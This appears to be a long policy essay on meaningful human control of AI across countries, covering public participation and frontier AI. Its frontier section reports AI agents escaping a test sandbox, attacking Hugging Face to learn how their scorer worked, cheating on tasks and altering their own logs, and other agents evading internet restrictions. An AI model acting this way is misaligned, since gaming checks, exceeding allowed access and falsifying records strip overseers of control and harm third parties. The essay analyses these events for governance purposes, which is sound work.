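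Public attitudes are a poor guide to a country's laws. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, 16 per cent of South Koreans said they were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 50 per cent of Americans. Yet South Korea, unlike the United States, has a national law requiring human supervision. Japan and South Korea share much of their Confucian heritage but chose very different AI laws. This evidence contradicts the claim that East Asian culture rules out a principle of human control.

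### Is an individual controller the right starting point?

The philosophers Sábëlo Mhlambi and Simona Tiribelli argued in 2023 that AI ethics relies on a mainly Western, liberal idea of autonomy, in which rational individuals govern themselves. They think this idea misses many harms, especially to people already living with the consequences of colonialism. They propose a relational idea of autonomy that draws partly on Ubuntu, a southern African ethical tradition often summed up in the saying that a person is a person through other persons. On this view, people develop and exercise their freedom through relationships, so a system can harm them by damaging those relationships even if it leaves each individual free to choose.

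Confucian philosophers reach a similar conclusion by different reasoning. Roger Ames describes a person as made up of roles, such as daughter, teacher or neighbour, rather than as an individual who exists before taking them on. Pak-Hang Wong has argued since 2012 that a Confucian ethics of technology should ask how a technology affects these roles and the harmony between people. Harmony here allows for differences, since Confucius praised people who could live in harmony without all being the same.

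Suppose a woman with a low income belongs to a savings group whose members guarantee one another's loans. A bank uses a model to score her as an individual and refuses her a loan. She asks for a human reviewer. He has plenty of time and full authority over her file, but the bank's criteria include only her own income and debts, so he confirms the refusal, even though the group would have repaid the loan.

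A relational account would require a bank to ask savings groups which facts about a borrower should count before anyone reviewed a borrower's file. The bank would also assess how its lending affects the groups as well as individual customers. After a mistake, it would try to repair its relationship with the group in addition to correcting the score. A Confucian might add that a loan officer has duties to borrowers beyond processing their files correctly. The officer needs practice in judging people's circumstances, which he won't get by confirming scores.

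The theory of meaningful human control can accommodate much of this. The group's promise to repay can be one of the moral reasons that a system must track. The tracing condition requires one responsible person but allows others to share the responsibility. This condition is worth keeping because, if responsibility falls only on a whole community or company, the rejected borrower may find no one who will answer her.

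African philosophers also disagree about how far the community comes first. Ifeanyi Menkiti held that the community defines the person and takes priority over the individual. Kwame Gyekye replied that people also have their own rights and can question their community's values. The woman might, for instance, want the bank to judge her separately because she has quarrelled with the leader of her savings group. Gyekye's view allows her to ask for that, and it is much easier to combine with a right to individual review.

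The strongest reply to the philosophical objection is that people can accept the same rule for different reasons. The philosopher Jacques Maritain, who took part in UNESCO's work on human rights in the late 1940s, reported that supporters of violently opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights, provided that nobody asked them why. John Rawls later developed the idea of an "overlapping consensus", in which people endorse the same political principles from within different moral outlooks. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues from Britain and China argued in 2020 that countries can cooperate on practical questions about AI without first agreeing on deeper values.

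This works well for the rule that someone must be able to reconsider a serious refusal. A liberal can support the rule because the borrower has rights, a follower of Ubuntu because the bank owes the borrower recognition as a member of a community, and a Confucian because the officer's role requires it. It works less well when the reviewer decides the case, because these reasons may lead to different conclusions about whether the group's guarantee counts. The relational objection is therefore a sound criticism of any version of the principle that gives control only to operators and companies and ignores the groups whose lives a system changes, but it does not refute the principle itself.

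### Rules that a country cannot enforce

Many governments accept the principle but lack the means to apply it. Effective oversight requires people who understand the system, access to its records, and an authority that companies take seriously. In July 2024, the African Union endorsed a continental AI strategy that asks member states to build skills, data resources and computing infrastructure as well as laws and institutions. The strategy is not binding, and governments would have to provide most of the money themselves or attract it from donors and investors.

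In 2014, two years before the EU adopted the GDPR, the African Union adopted a convention on cybersecurity and data protection. Like the GDPR, it has a rule against serious decisions made solely by automated means. The convention needed ratification by 15 of the union's 55 members to take effect, and it reached that number only in 2023.

Under Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019, a company that makes a significant decision about someone solely by automated means must inform that person in writing. The person can then ask the company to reconsider, or to make a new decision that is not solely automated. This gives borrowers more protection than Brazilian law does, which matters because many Kenyans borrow through phone apps that decide within minutes.

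The Kenyan data protection authority can also act. In 2023 it fined Mulla Pride, which ran two loan apps, almost 3 million shillings (about $20,000) for using contact details obtained from third parties to send people threatening messages and calls. The victims could show the authority what they had received, but a borrower who suspects that a model penalises her neighbourhood has no such evidence. To check this, the authority would need thousands of loan records and a statistician, and perhaps the model itself. Two of the best-known loan apps in Kenya, Tala and Branch, belong to companies based in California, so the engineers who could explain a model may be outside the authority's reach.

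A strict worldwide minimum standard could even favour foreign companies. A large American lender may already keep the kind of decision logs that Liu and Xu propose, while a start-up in Nairobi would have to pay for storage and software before it made a profit.

Technical aid is the obvious answer, and Liu and Xu propose it. Donors can train inspectors and pay for laboratories. Countries can also share a team of specialists, which would cost each of them less than building its own. They could rely partly on foreign inspections too, as many medicines regulators do with other authorities' drug assessments. But an inspection in Germany would show little about how a loan model treats borrowers in Kisumu, because the data and customers would be different.

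To give an inspector access, a government also needs legal power over the supplier, which aid does not provide. South Korea requires large foreign AI companies without a Korean office to appoint a domestic representative, and Kenya could likewise make a lending licence conditional on access to decision records. A company is more likely to accept such terms in a large market than in a small one it could leave with little loss. African countries could bargain better by setting the same condition together, but the slow ratification of their 2014 convention suggests this would take years.

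These replies answer the objection from unequal capacity less well than they answer the others. A country can agree fully with a global rule and still be unable to check a single model. Longer deadlines would help only if the country gained inspectors and access to models in the meantime. Until then, its government could require something that takes little expertise to verify, such as a named employee in the country who can reverse a loan refusal and must reply to the borrower by a fixed date.

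## Public participation in deciding how AI is controlled

The second of the two imaginary banks may well have meaningful human control over its loan model, but no borrower had a say in it. The credit officer and the developers decided alone which factors should count. Nobody asked, for example, whether a savings group's promise to repay should be one of them. Liu and Xu object to leaving such choices to technical elites. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that organises public input on AI, makes a similar case about AI agents in *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, warning that choices about autonomy and oversight are "being made by default".

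People who live with a system's decisions suffer from its mistakes, and they often know things that its designers don't. Borrowers, for example, don't need to know statistics to say which mistakes a bank should try hardest to avoid when it uses a model to decide on loans. Elected governments represent borrowers in a democracy, but few people choose a party for its views on loan models.

Participation can take several forms, illustrated here by a bank deciding whether to use an AI model that affects its borrowers. In a *consultation*, the bank asks borrowers for their views and then decides alone. In a *deliberation*, borrowers learn about the subject, hear opposing arguments and discuss them before giving their views. Under *co-decision*, the bank cannot use the model until the borrowers' representatives agree or a neutral body settles the dispute. With a *veto*, the representatives can stop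 the model but cannot change it. Deliberation describes how people form their opinions, while the other three terms describe how much power they have over the decision, so even a careful deliberation may have no more effect than an online survey.

### Taiwan's assembly on online information

On 23 March 2024, Taiwan's digital ministry held an online assembly on how large internet platforms should use AI against false information. The ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and received 1,760 valid replies, a response rate of less than 1 per cent. The organisers selected a group of respondents that matched the population by gender, age and region, and added some digital professionals. In all, 447 people spent the afternoon discussing four questions in small groups and asking experts their own questions. The organisers surveyed them before and after the discussions, a method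 called deliberative polling.

The first question was whether to strengthen the platforms' self-regulation or government supervision. According to *Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity Citizens' Deliberative Assembly*, by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, 85 per cent of participants agreed afterwards that the platforms should bear primary responsibility, and 86 per cent agreed that the government should. At least 71 per cent therefore agreed with both statements, so the ministry could choose either approach.

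After the discussion, support for making platforms disclose their algorithms fell from 83 to 56 per cent, the largest shift in the survey. Support for suspending AI systems that break the standards fell by 7 points but remained above 80 per cent. The survey had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the other citizens, the experts or the briefing material caused these changes.

In April the ministry discussed the results with large international technology companies, which were open to letting its new evaluation centre test their language models. The companies also described their existing and forthcoming labelling and detection tools. The ministry also links the assembly to an anti-fraud bill that parliament passed that July. The draft required advertising platforms to keep fraud out of their ads and to label deepfakes of people.

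The assembly may have helped the bill, but it probably did not inspire it. Audrey Tang, the digital minister at the time, presents the assembly as a response to fraudulent advertisements, but none of its four questions mentioned fraud or advertising, and *Taiwan Counters FIMI* (Yu, 2024) dates the government and parliament's shift towards fighting fraud to 2022. *Deliberative Polling on Utilizing AI to Enhance Information Integrity* (Yi-Cheng Liu, 2024) classifies the assembly as "involve", the middle step on a common five-step scale that runs from informing the public to letting it decide.

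### How Polis finds agreement

Polis is open-source software for finding agreement in much larger groups. Participants write short statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on each other's, but cannot reply to one another. The software records the votes in a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. It then uses principal component analysis, a statistical method that condenses many columns into a few, to draw a map on which people who voted alike are close together. K-means clustering then sorts the participants into groups based on their positions on the map. According to *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026), the software allows at most five groups, and choosing the right number can be difficult even in good conditions.

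Imagine that 100 people discuss AI in lending, and that Polis finds a group A with 70 members and a group B with 30.

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone agrees | Consensus score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person should review a refused loan on request. | 90% | 80% | 87% | 0.72 |
| Banks may use shopping data to offer cheaper loans. | 100% | 30% | 79% | 0.30 |
| Banks should say which factors lowered a score. | 70% | 80% | 73% | 0.56 |

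The consensus score multiplies the shares of agreement in the groups, so the first statement gets 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The statement on shopping data would come second if everyone's votes were counted together, but it comes last on the consensus score because most of group B rejects it. The real software also moves each share slightly towards 50 per cent, so that a statement with only two early votes cannot get a perfect score. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes the aim as finding opinions that people both inside and outside any given group probably approve of.

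Group B counts as much as group A although it is smaller, so it can't simply be outvoted, but a minority spread across both groups still can be. If five blind borrowers object to reviews that work only through an app, but otherwise vote like everyone else, their objection barely affects the score. The score also depends on how many groups the software finds. If 90 per cent of each group agrees, the score is 0.81 with two groups and 0.59 with five.

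### Public rules for a chatbot

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used Polis to let members of the public write principles for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which builds on Anthropic's method of training a model with a "constitution", a list of principles the model uses to compare possible answers.

A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region. The researchers excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, because such people had struggled with the task in a trial. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and irrelevant proposals, which left 275 statements. They ranked these by consensus score and kept the top ones until they had 95 distinct ideas,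 as many as in Anthropic's own constitution. The lowest accepted score was about 0.723, so even the first statement in the lending example would have narrowly missed the cutoff.

The two constitutions shared about half of their ideas. The public one put more emphasis on impartiality and on being accessible to people with disabilities. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The models performed almost identically on language and mathematics tests, and people who chatted with them found them about equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public constitution showed less bias in all nine social categories tested, with a comparatively large improvement for disability. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained the scientific consensus, while the other model refused to answer. However, it declined to answer questions of political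 opinion more often than the other model did.

These results suggest that public input need not make a model worse, but they are weaker evidence that the public controlled the model. The researchers had no direct measure of whether it followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated this for a specific principle. The researchers also left the model to decide what to do when two principles conflict, which often determines the outcome in hard cases.

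*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process involves a kind of majority rule. The consensus score partly addresses this, since a statement with 79 per cent support can lose to one with 73 per cent. But the researchers found only two opinion groups, so many minorities had to rely on other people's votes.

In March 2024, Anthropic added one principle from the experiment, on respect for disability rights, to the constitution of its Claude 3 models. The participants had no say in which principle Anthropic chose and could not correct the models afterwards.

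### A forum in the United States and India

In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India discussed how AI agents should work. The companies involved were Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*. The lab recruited nationally representative samples and used deliberative polling on the same online platform as in Taiwan. Academics and non-profit organisations checked the briefing material for balance.

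Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of medical and financial uses. They were more open to these if the agent protected their privacy or needed the user's approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask about cultural norms instead of guessing them from a user's location or language.

People in two such different countries wanted a person in the loop, which is encouraging for a shared principle. But an approval button may not give them the control they want. In the lending and hiring experiments described earlier, people regularly accepted biased recommendations that they could have rejected. The forum can show that people want control over their agents, but finding out which safeguard provides it takes a different kind of study.

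Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* calls the forum a "public consultation" and names no product that changed as a result. A European process that involved more countries had no more power. About 150 randomly selected people from all 27 EU states gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democracy, which covered AI among many other topics. The Commission said the recommendations would inform its work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*.

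### German works councils

If the first bank were in Germany, its clerk could have more influence than any of these participants. In firms with at least five permanent employees, staff can elect a works council to represent them. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement to introduce or use technology for monitoring employees' behaviour or performance. Südwesttextil's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), a position paper by an employers' association, explains that the rule applies even if monitoring is only theoretically possible. In practice, the rule therefore covers most AI systems at work.

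If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. The board has a neutral chair, and each side appoints half of the other members. The council therefore has a right of co-decision, not a permanent veto. But courts can stop an employer that goes ahead alone, and they have interpreted the right broadly. In 2016 the Federal Labour Court ruled that a blood donation service needed its works council's agreement before letting visitors post on its Facebook page, because they might comment on how employees behaved. In 2024, however, a Hamburg court found no right of co-decision over employees' use of ChatGPT through private accounts.

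Covington's *Works council rights in AI implementation projects* (2026), a law firm's guide, says the council has only a right to information or consultation on some other AI projects. Another firm's guide, CMS's *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI*, includes a say over guidelines for selecting staff among the council's enforceable rights, but notes that the EU's AI Act adds no wider ones. Since 2021 German law has also made it easier for a council that must assess an AI system to bring in an expert at the employer's expense, which is a practical answer to the worry that ordinary people know too little to take part.

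The two sides usually record the result in a works agreement, which binds the employer. Agreements on AI are common enough that the industry association Bitkom published a guide to them, *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mitbestimmung* (2026). At the first bank, the software could record how quickly the clerk works and how often she overrides a score. The council could refuse to agree until the bank promised not to use these records to discipline her. It could also bargain for more time per file, which would help her catch mistakes.

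Works councils give no say to rejected applicants or to most private-sector employees in Germany, whose workplaces have no council. In *Künstliche Intelligenz, die Herausforderungen sind jetzt!*, Kuttner (2026) complains that the law is only backward-looking. He wants employers to introduce AI in stages, starting with a demonstration, then a pilot, then general use. He would also require them to disclose the effects on jobs and spend part of the productivity gains on training.

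### Advice or control

Only the works council takes part in control, while the other participants give advice. If those participants had said no, Taiwan's ministry could still have gone ahead with its plans, Anthropic could have kept its constitution, and the six companies could have launched their agents unchanged. A German employer whose works council said no would have had to negotiate or wait for the conciliation board. But the council is the least representative of the people a system affects, since it speaks only for the staff.

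Public advice can still decide the outcome if the government commits beforehand to following it. In 2017 South Korea paused construction of two nuclear reactors and promised to respect the recommendation of a citizens' panel. About 60 per cent of the panel favoured finishing the reactors, and construction resumed. None of the AI processes began with such a promise.

Public participation can easily become a token gesture. *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) finds that the summits have invited more researchers and civil society groups without giving them meaningful influence on decisions. At the weapons talks, campaigners could not even be sure of being admitted. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* reports that the project's public evaluations affected how companies tuned and released models in 2025, but this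 is the project's own assessment. A company could make its response to public recommendations easier to check by answering each one in writing and giving a reason for every refusal.

Organisers also influence the outcome by choosing the question. The American and Indian participants discussed "complex questions the AI industry is considering", according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In*, which is different from discussing whether companies should build such agents at all. Polis gives participants more freedom because they write the statements, but Huang and colleagues still removed a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because changing the constitution could not give the model that ability. This was a reasonable decision about training, but the proposal was about who should learn of a danger. Organisers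 could pass such proposals on to someone who can act on them.

Random invitations don't guarantee a representative group. At an assembly in Taiwan, 88 per cent of participants had a college degree or more, and 93 per cent needed a computer or the internet for work, although the organisers had aimed for about half. They weighted the results by gender, age and region, but not by education. People who rarely use a computer may have the most trouble contesting an automated decision, but the assembly included few of them. An open call for comments is usually even less representative, because it attracts mainly organisations and people who already care about the subject.

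Deliberation is also slow compared with AI development. The European panel took three months, during which a company may release several models. Researchers have therefore tried to simulate citizens with language models. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested this on the South Korean panel, creating 498 simulated participants from real survey records. The simulated participants reproduced neither the panel's initial opinions nor how these changed. Debating did not consistently bring them closer to the real panel than reasoning alone did, so simulation cannot yet reliably replace a real panel. But the question of which actions need a user's approval changes much less often than the models do, so an assembly could decide it and review the decision every few years.

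### Could assemblies give an international principle legitimacy?

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance gives every government a seat, but governments don't necessarily want what others want. IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that, in more than 1,500 written submissions before the first meeting, governments were the only group that put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. This difference is a reason to ask the public directly, although the submissions are not an opinion poll.

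A campaign for a "citizens' track" wants the public to help decide how AI is controlled. Davies argues in *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* that AI governance will lack legitimacy and risk a public backlash unless affected people help to shape it. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) lists one possible design, in which local partners hold assemblies under a common framework and combine the results in a global report. The organisation's *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) claims that informed citizens across the world share many hopes and fears about AI.

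That may be true, but existing assemblies are a weak test of it. They used different questions and briefing material, and many were small. For instance, an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland in November 2025 had 40 members and made 20 proposals, according to the EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026). People in two countries can also both ask for "human oversight" when one group means oversight by a doctor and the other by a government agency.

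A single global assembly avoids this problem because everyone discusses the same question. The organisers of the Global Citizens' Assembly on food and climate have shown that they can run one. An algorithm picked points on a world map according to population, with a slight preference for regions threatened by climate change, and local organisations then looked for candidates near those points. According to *Climate and food from a global perspective*, the 105 members were to meet online for 14 three-hour sessions between January and March 2026. They had finished their international sessions by late March. In *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) want a similar assembly for AI.

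It is much less clear that governments would listen. An earlier global assembly, with 100 members, presented a declaration at the 2021 climate conference in Glasgow, but no government had to act on it. An assembly of 105 has one member for about every 78 million people, so most countries have no member. A government that dislikes the result could reasonably object that nobody from its country took part.

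*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay by Landemore and Audrey Tang (2026), is more optimistic. It argues that rival companies and governments would slow down if they could trust each other to do the same, which requires a witness credible to all sides, and that an assembly independent of them could be that witness. The philosopher Cristina Lafont has raised a serious objection to giving such bodies authority: the rest of the public neither chose the members nor took part in their discussions, so deferring to an assembly gives citizens no more control than deferring to experts.

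National assemblies have a better claim to be heard by their own governments, but those governments also decide whether to hold them and what they may discuss. Some assemblies might still be possible in China. In 2005, officials in the Chinese township of Zeguo let randomly selected residents rank public works projects, then funded the projects the residents preferred. But it is hard to imagine China holding a national assembly on whether the state should control what chatbots may write.

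Citizens' assemblies are more likely to strengthen a narrow principle than a general one. Brazil, Germany, Kenya and China could each give a random group of citizens the same briefing and ask whether people refused a loan should get a human reviewer, even if that made small loans slightly more expensive. If the groups all supported the rule, that would weaken the claim that a country's people or culture reject it, though it would not bind any government.

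## Frontier AI: keeping the most capable systems under control

Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, is harder to confine than a bank's loan model, which has a defined purpose and lending staff who can take over if it fails. Developers now run frontier models as agents that write and execute code, use the internet and delegate work to other agents, sometimes for hours. Nobody can list in advance everything such an agent might do, and requiring a person to approve every step would slow it to human speed. Control therefore depends first on the developer, who must be able to direct, correct and stop the system.

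### What counts as loss of control

The EU has the broadest definition, set out in a voluntary code of practice that helps companies comply with the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Those rules are separate from the Act's oversight duties for high-risk systems. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the code's safety chapter, covers risks from "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The word "reliably" extends the definition to models that a company can usually, but not always, shut down.

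California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI developers, uses the term "loss of control" without defining it. According to the copy in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025), developers have 15 days after discovering a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury to report it. They must also report a model that deceives them in order to subvert their controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

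The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by a panel of experts led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses the strictest definition of loss of control. It applies the term only to systems that operate outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. It separately discusses a "passive" loss of control, in which people rely on AI so heavily that they stop deciding for themselves. The clerk who approves every score at the first of the two imaginary banks is a small example of this passive form.

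If an agent ignored an order to stop and its developer cut the power an hour later, the incident would concern the EU. California would require a report only if someone was hurt or the agent had used deception. The incident would not meet the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition of loss of control, because the developer regained control easily.

The European definition also has practical consequences. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that providers must always assess loss of control and three other risks, and reduce any unacceptable risk to an acceptable level. Companies that sign the code also promise to base decisions to develop, release and use a model on that assessment, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025). But these companies set their own criteria for acceptable risk.

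The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names three conditions for the severe scenarios: a system must be able to undermine control, tend to do so, and have access to something important, such as a power grid or a cloud computing account. Experts disagree about how likely these scenarios are. Some think that AI will never become capable enough or that monitoring will catch problems in time, while others consider human extinction plausible. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026), a sceptical review, finds loss of control only weakly plausible but still recommends monitoring the capabilities that could lead to it. Government institutes also differ in their priorities. South Korea's AI safety institute covers loss of control, while its American counterpart concentrates on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons,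 according to the review.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit weaknesses in software. The models ran with fewer safeguards than OpenAI's public products and were supposed to stay off the internet. Instead, they escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July and reported it to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were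 the attackers until 20 July.

OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to study the agents' behaviour together with Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that roughly 700 had joined the attack.

The test contained very hard tasks, some of which may have had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. Most of the agents had already obtained the answers by cheating, but their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring software to reject answers found that way. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it. This was pointless because OpenAI's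 version of the scorer did not check how an agent had found its answer.

The agents failed the tracking condition of meaningful human control because they pursued a score instead of responding to the relevant human reasons. They were even mistaken about how OpenAI calculated the score. Those reasons did appear in the agents' reasoning. One agent noted that attacking an outside company was "arguably unauthorized". Another stopped over a similar concern, and a third agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. A system can evidently state a good reason against an action without acting on that reason.

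Like the clerk with her veto, OpenAI had the power to stop the agents but lacked the information to use it, so its main failure was in not noticing what they were doing. One of its teams had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not recognise the significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

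Agents also altered records of their own actions. Liu and Xu want every country to require decision logs for high-risk systems, but logs are poor evidence if the system can edit them. Developers would have to store the logs where no agent can reach them.

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company saw it as much as a failure of alignment as of security. Alignment is the fit between a system's goals and its developers' intentions. OpenAI isolated the model mainly responsible, delayed training runs for its most advanced models and began using more computing power to monitor what agents write as they reason.

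The incident fits the European description of loss of control, since OpenAI could not reliably direct its models. Because nobody was injured, it would count under California's law only if the altered records amounted to deception that made a catastrophe materially more likely. It does not meet the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition, because OpenAI regained control soon after noticing. The report, published in February, also judged that AI systems could not yet combine the relevant abilities over long periods in real environments, but in July hundreds of agents did much of this for several days. They did not show that they could survive a determined attempt to shut them down, so it is still reasonable to doubt the extreme scenarios.

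### What scientists and public figures have demanded

Researchers had asked governments to prevent such behaviour well before the incident. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together leading Chinese and Western scientists. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* compares them to the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War contributed to nuclear arms treaties. The participants include Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, who have all won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. According to *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, Yao signed the Oxford, Beijing and Venice statements, and Hinton signed the last two.

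At the first meeting, near Oxford in October 2023, the scientists asked governments to register models above a certain capability and to require independent audits. They also wanted red lines that, if crossed, would trigger the immediate shutdown of a system and all its copies. They asked for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety.

The Beijing statement of March 2024 proposed five red lines. No AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance. None should unduly increase its own power. None should substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, or be able to carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm. No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines.

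In Venice that September, the scientists asked governments to make developers submit a high-confidence safety case before deploying a model whose capabilities exceed set thresholds. They also called for emergency agreements between countries and for research on verification. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists a fourth meeting, in Shanghai in July 2025, on the risk of misaligned AI. At that meeting, the scientists called for red lines that countries can verify and for an international body to coordinate safety authorities.

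OpenAI's agents came close to the Beijing line on cyberattacks: they attacked without human direction, although it is unclear whether the damage was serious enough to cross it. However, the line concerns what a system can do, and OpenAI says that its models can exploit weaknesses across several computer systems unless safeguards prevent it. No institution had the job of deciding whether an AI system had crossed the line, or the power to act if it had.

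Later appeals tried to put more pressure on governments. In September 2025 more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, published the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The signatories included Hinton, Bengio, the former Irish president Mary Robinson and the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba. They urged governments to agree on red lines with robust enforcement by the end of 2026, but left the exact lines to negotiation. None of the international agreements that governments had reached by November 2026 comes close to setting red lines with that kind of enforcement.

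A month after that call, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, published its Statement on Superintelligence. Superintelligence here means AI that outperforms people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The statement calls for a ban on developing it until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. More than 100,000 people have signed, including Hinton, Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the Trump ally Steve Bannon and Prince Harry.

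The red lines would let companies keep developing more capable models as long as these stay within specified limits. The superintelligence statement instead makes control a condition of building a whole class of systems, and puts the burden of proof on those who want to build them. Its weakness is that developers may not know a system belongs to that class until they have trained it.

### Slowing down alone or together

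Scientists have little power to enforce any of this, so much depends on whether companies will hold back voluntarily. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. It withdrew that promise in February 2026. According to the news site Semafor, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

This is good evidence of competitive pressure, because Anthropic presents itself as an unusually cautious company and gave up the commitment that best supported that claim. A sensible argument for the change is that if a careful company stops while careless ones continue, it loses influence and the most capable systems may end up less safe. But every company can apply this argument to itself, and if they all do, none will stop.

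Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in a September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies, for companies to coordinate how fast they advance, and for governments to cooperate worldwide. He believes that AI is beginning to speed up its own development across the industry. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators regardless of what others did. According to the news agency ANI, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to admit evaluators too.

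Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, suggested three days later that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, noting that Meta had already delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns. If companies do this whenever they find a problem, they can deal with a dangerous model without holding up the rest. But the public has to trust each company to recognise the danger and be willing to wait, and OpenAI did not recognise its own agents' attack for a week.

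President Donald Trump objects to slowing down in general. He said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The American speaker at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July had already emphasised adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

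A delay could hold back a model that might help researchers find a drug or engineers repair insecure software before criminals exploit it, and rivals abroad might not wait. Amodei's answer is coordination, but competitors who agree to slow down may break competition law unless governments approve the arrangement. A slowdown reduces risk only if developers use the time to improve their safeguards.

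Companies have shown that they can pause, at least after something goes wrong. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had suspended part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September OpenAI stopped all other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models after another agent got around an internet restriction. It said it would resume only once it was confident in additional safeguards. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, also reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

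These pauses weaken the claim that competition makes restraint impossible. But they were short or followed a company's own failures, and OpenAI began releasing its GPT-6 Astra model only six days after restarting the large training run. It is uncertain whether a company would stop for months because of a danger that had not yet caused an incident.

On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the chiefs of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding". On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force". The talks with China on AI risks, including the November summit in Shenzhen, are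 separate.

The accord makes it easier for the companies to accept outside scrutiny together, which reduces the burden on each. It does not require them to slow down, so Trump could sign it without changing his position. Its value depends largely on the auditors. In June 2026, an auditor who saw only written policies would probably have found nothing wrong with OpenAI's rules against unauthorised internet access, even though OpenAI's agents were already breaking them.

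### Can anyone verify control?

The usual proposal is the safety case, the same kind of structured argument that manufacturers must now make for driverless cars. *Safety Cases* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four arguments a developer could make. The simplest is that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe. If that is no longer true, the developer can argue that its controls would stop the model, or that the model would not cause harm even if it could. Finally, the developer can rely on the judgement of another AI system that has proved trustworthy.

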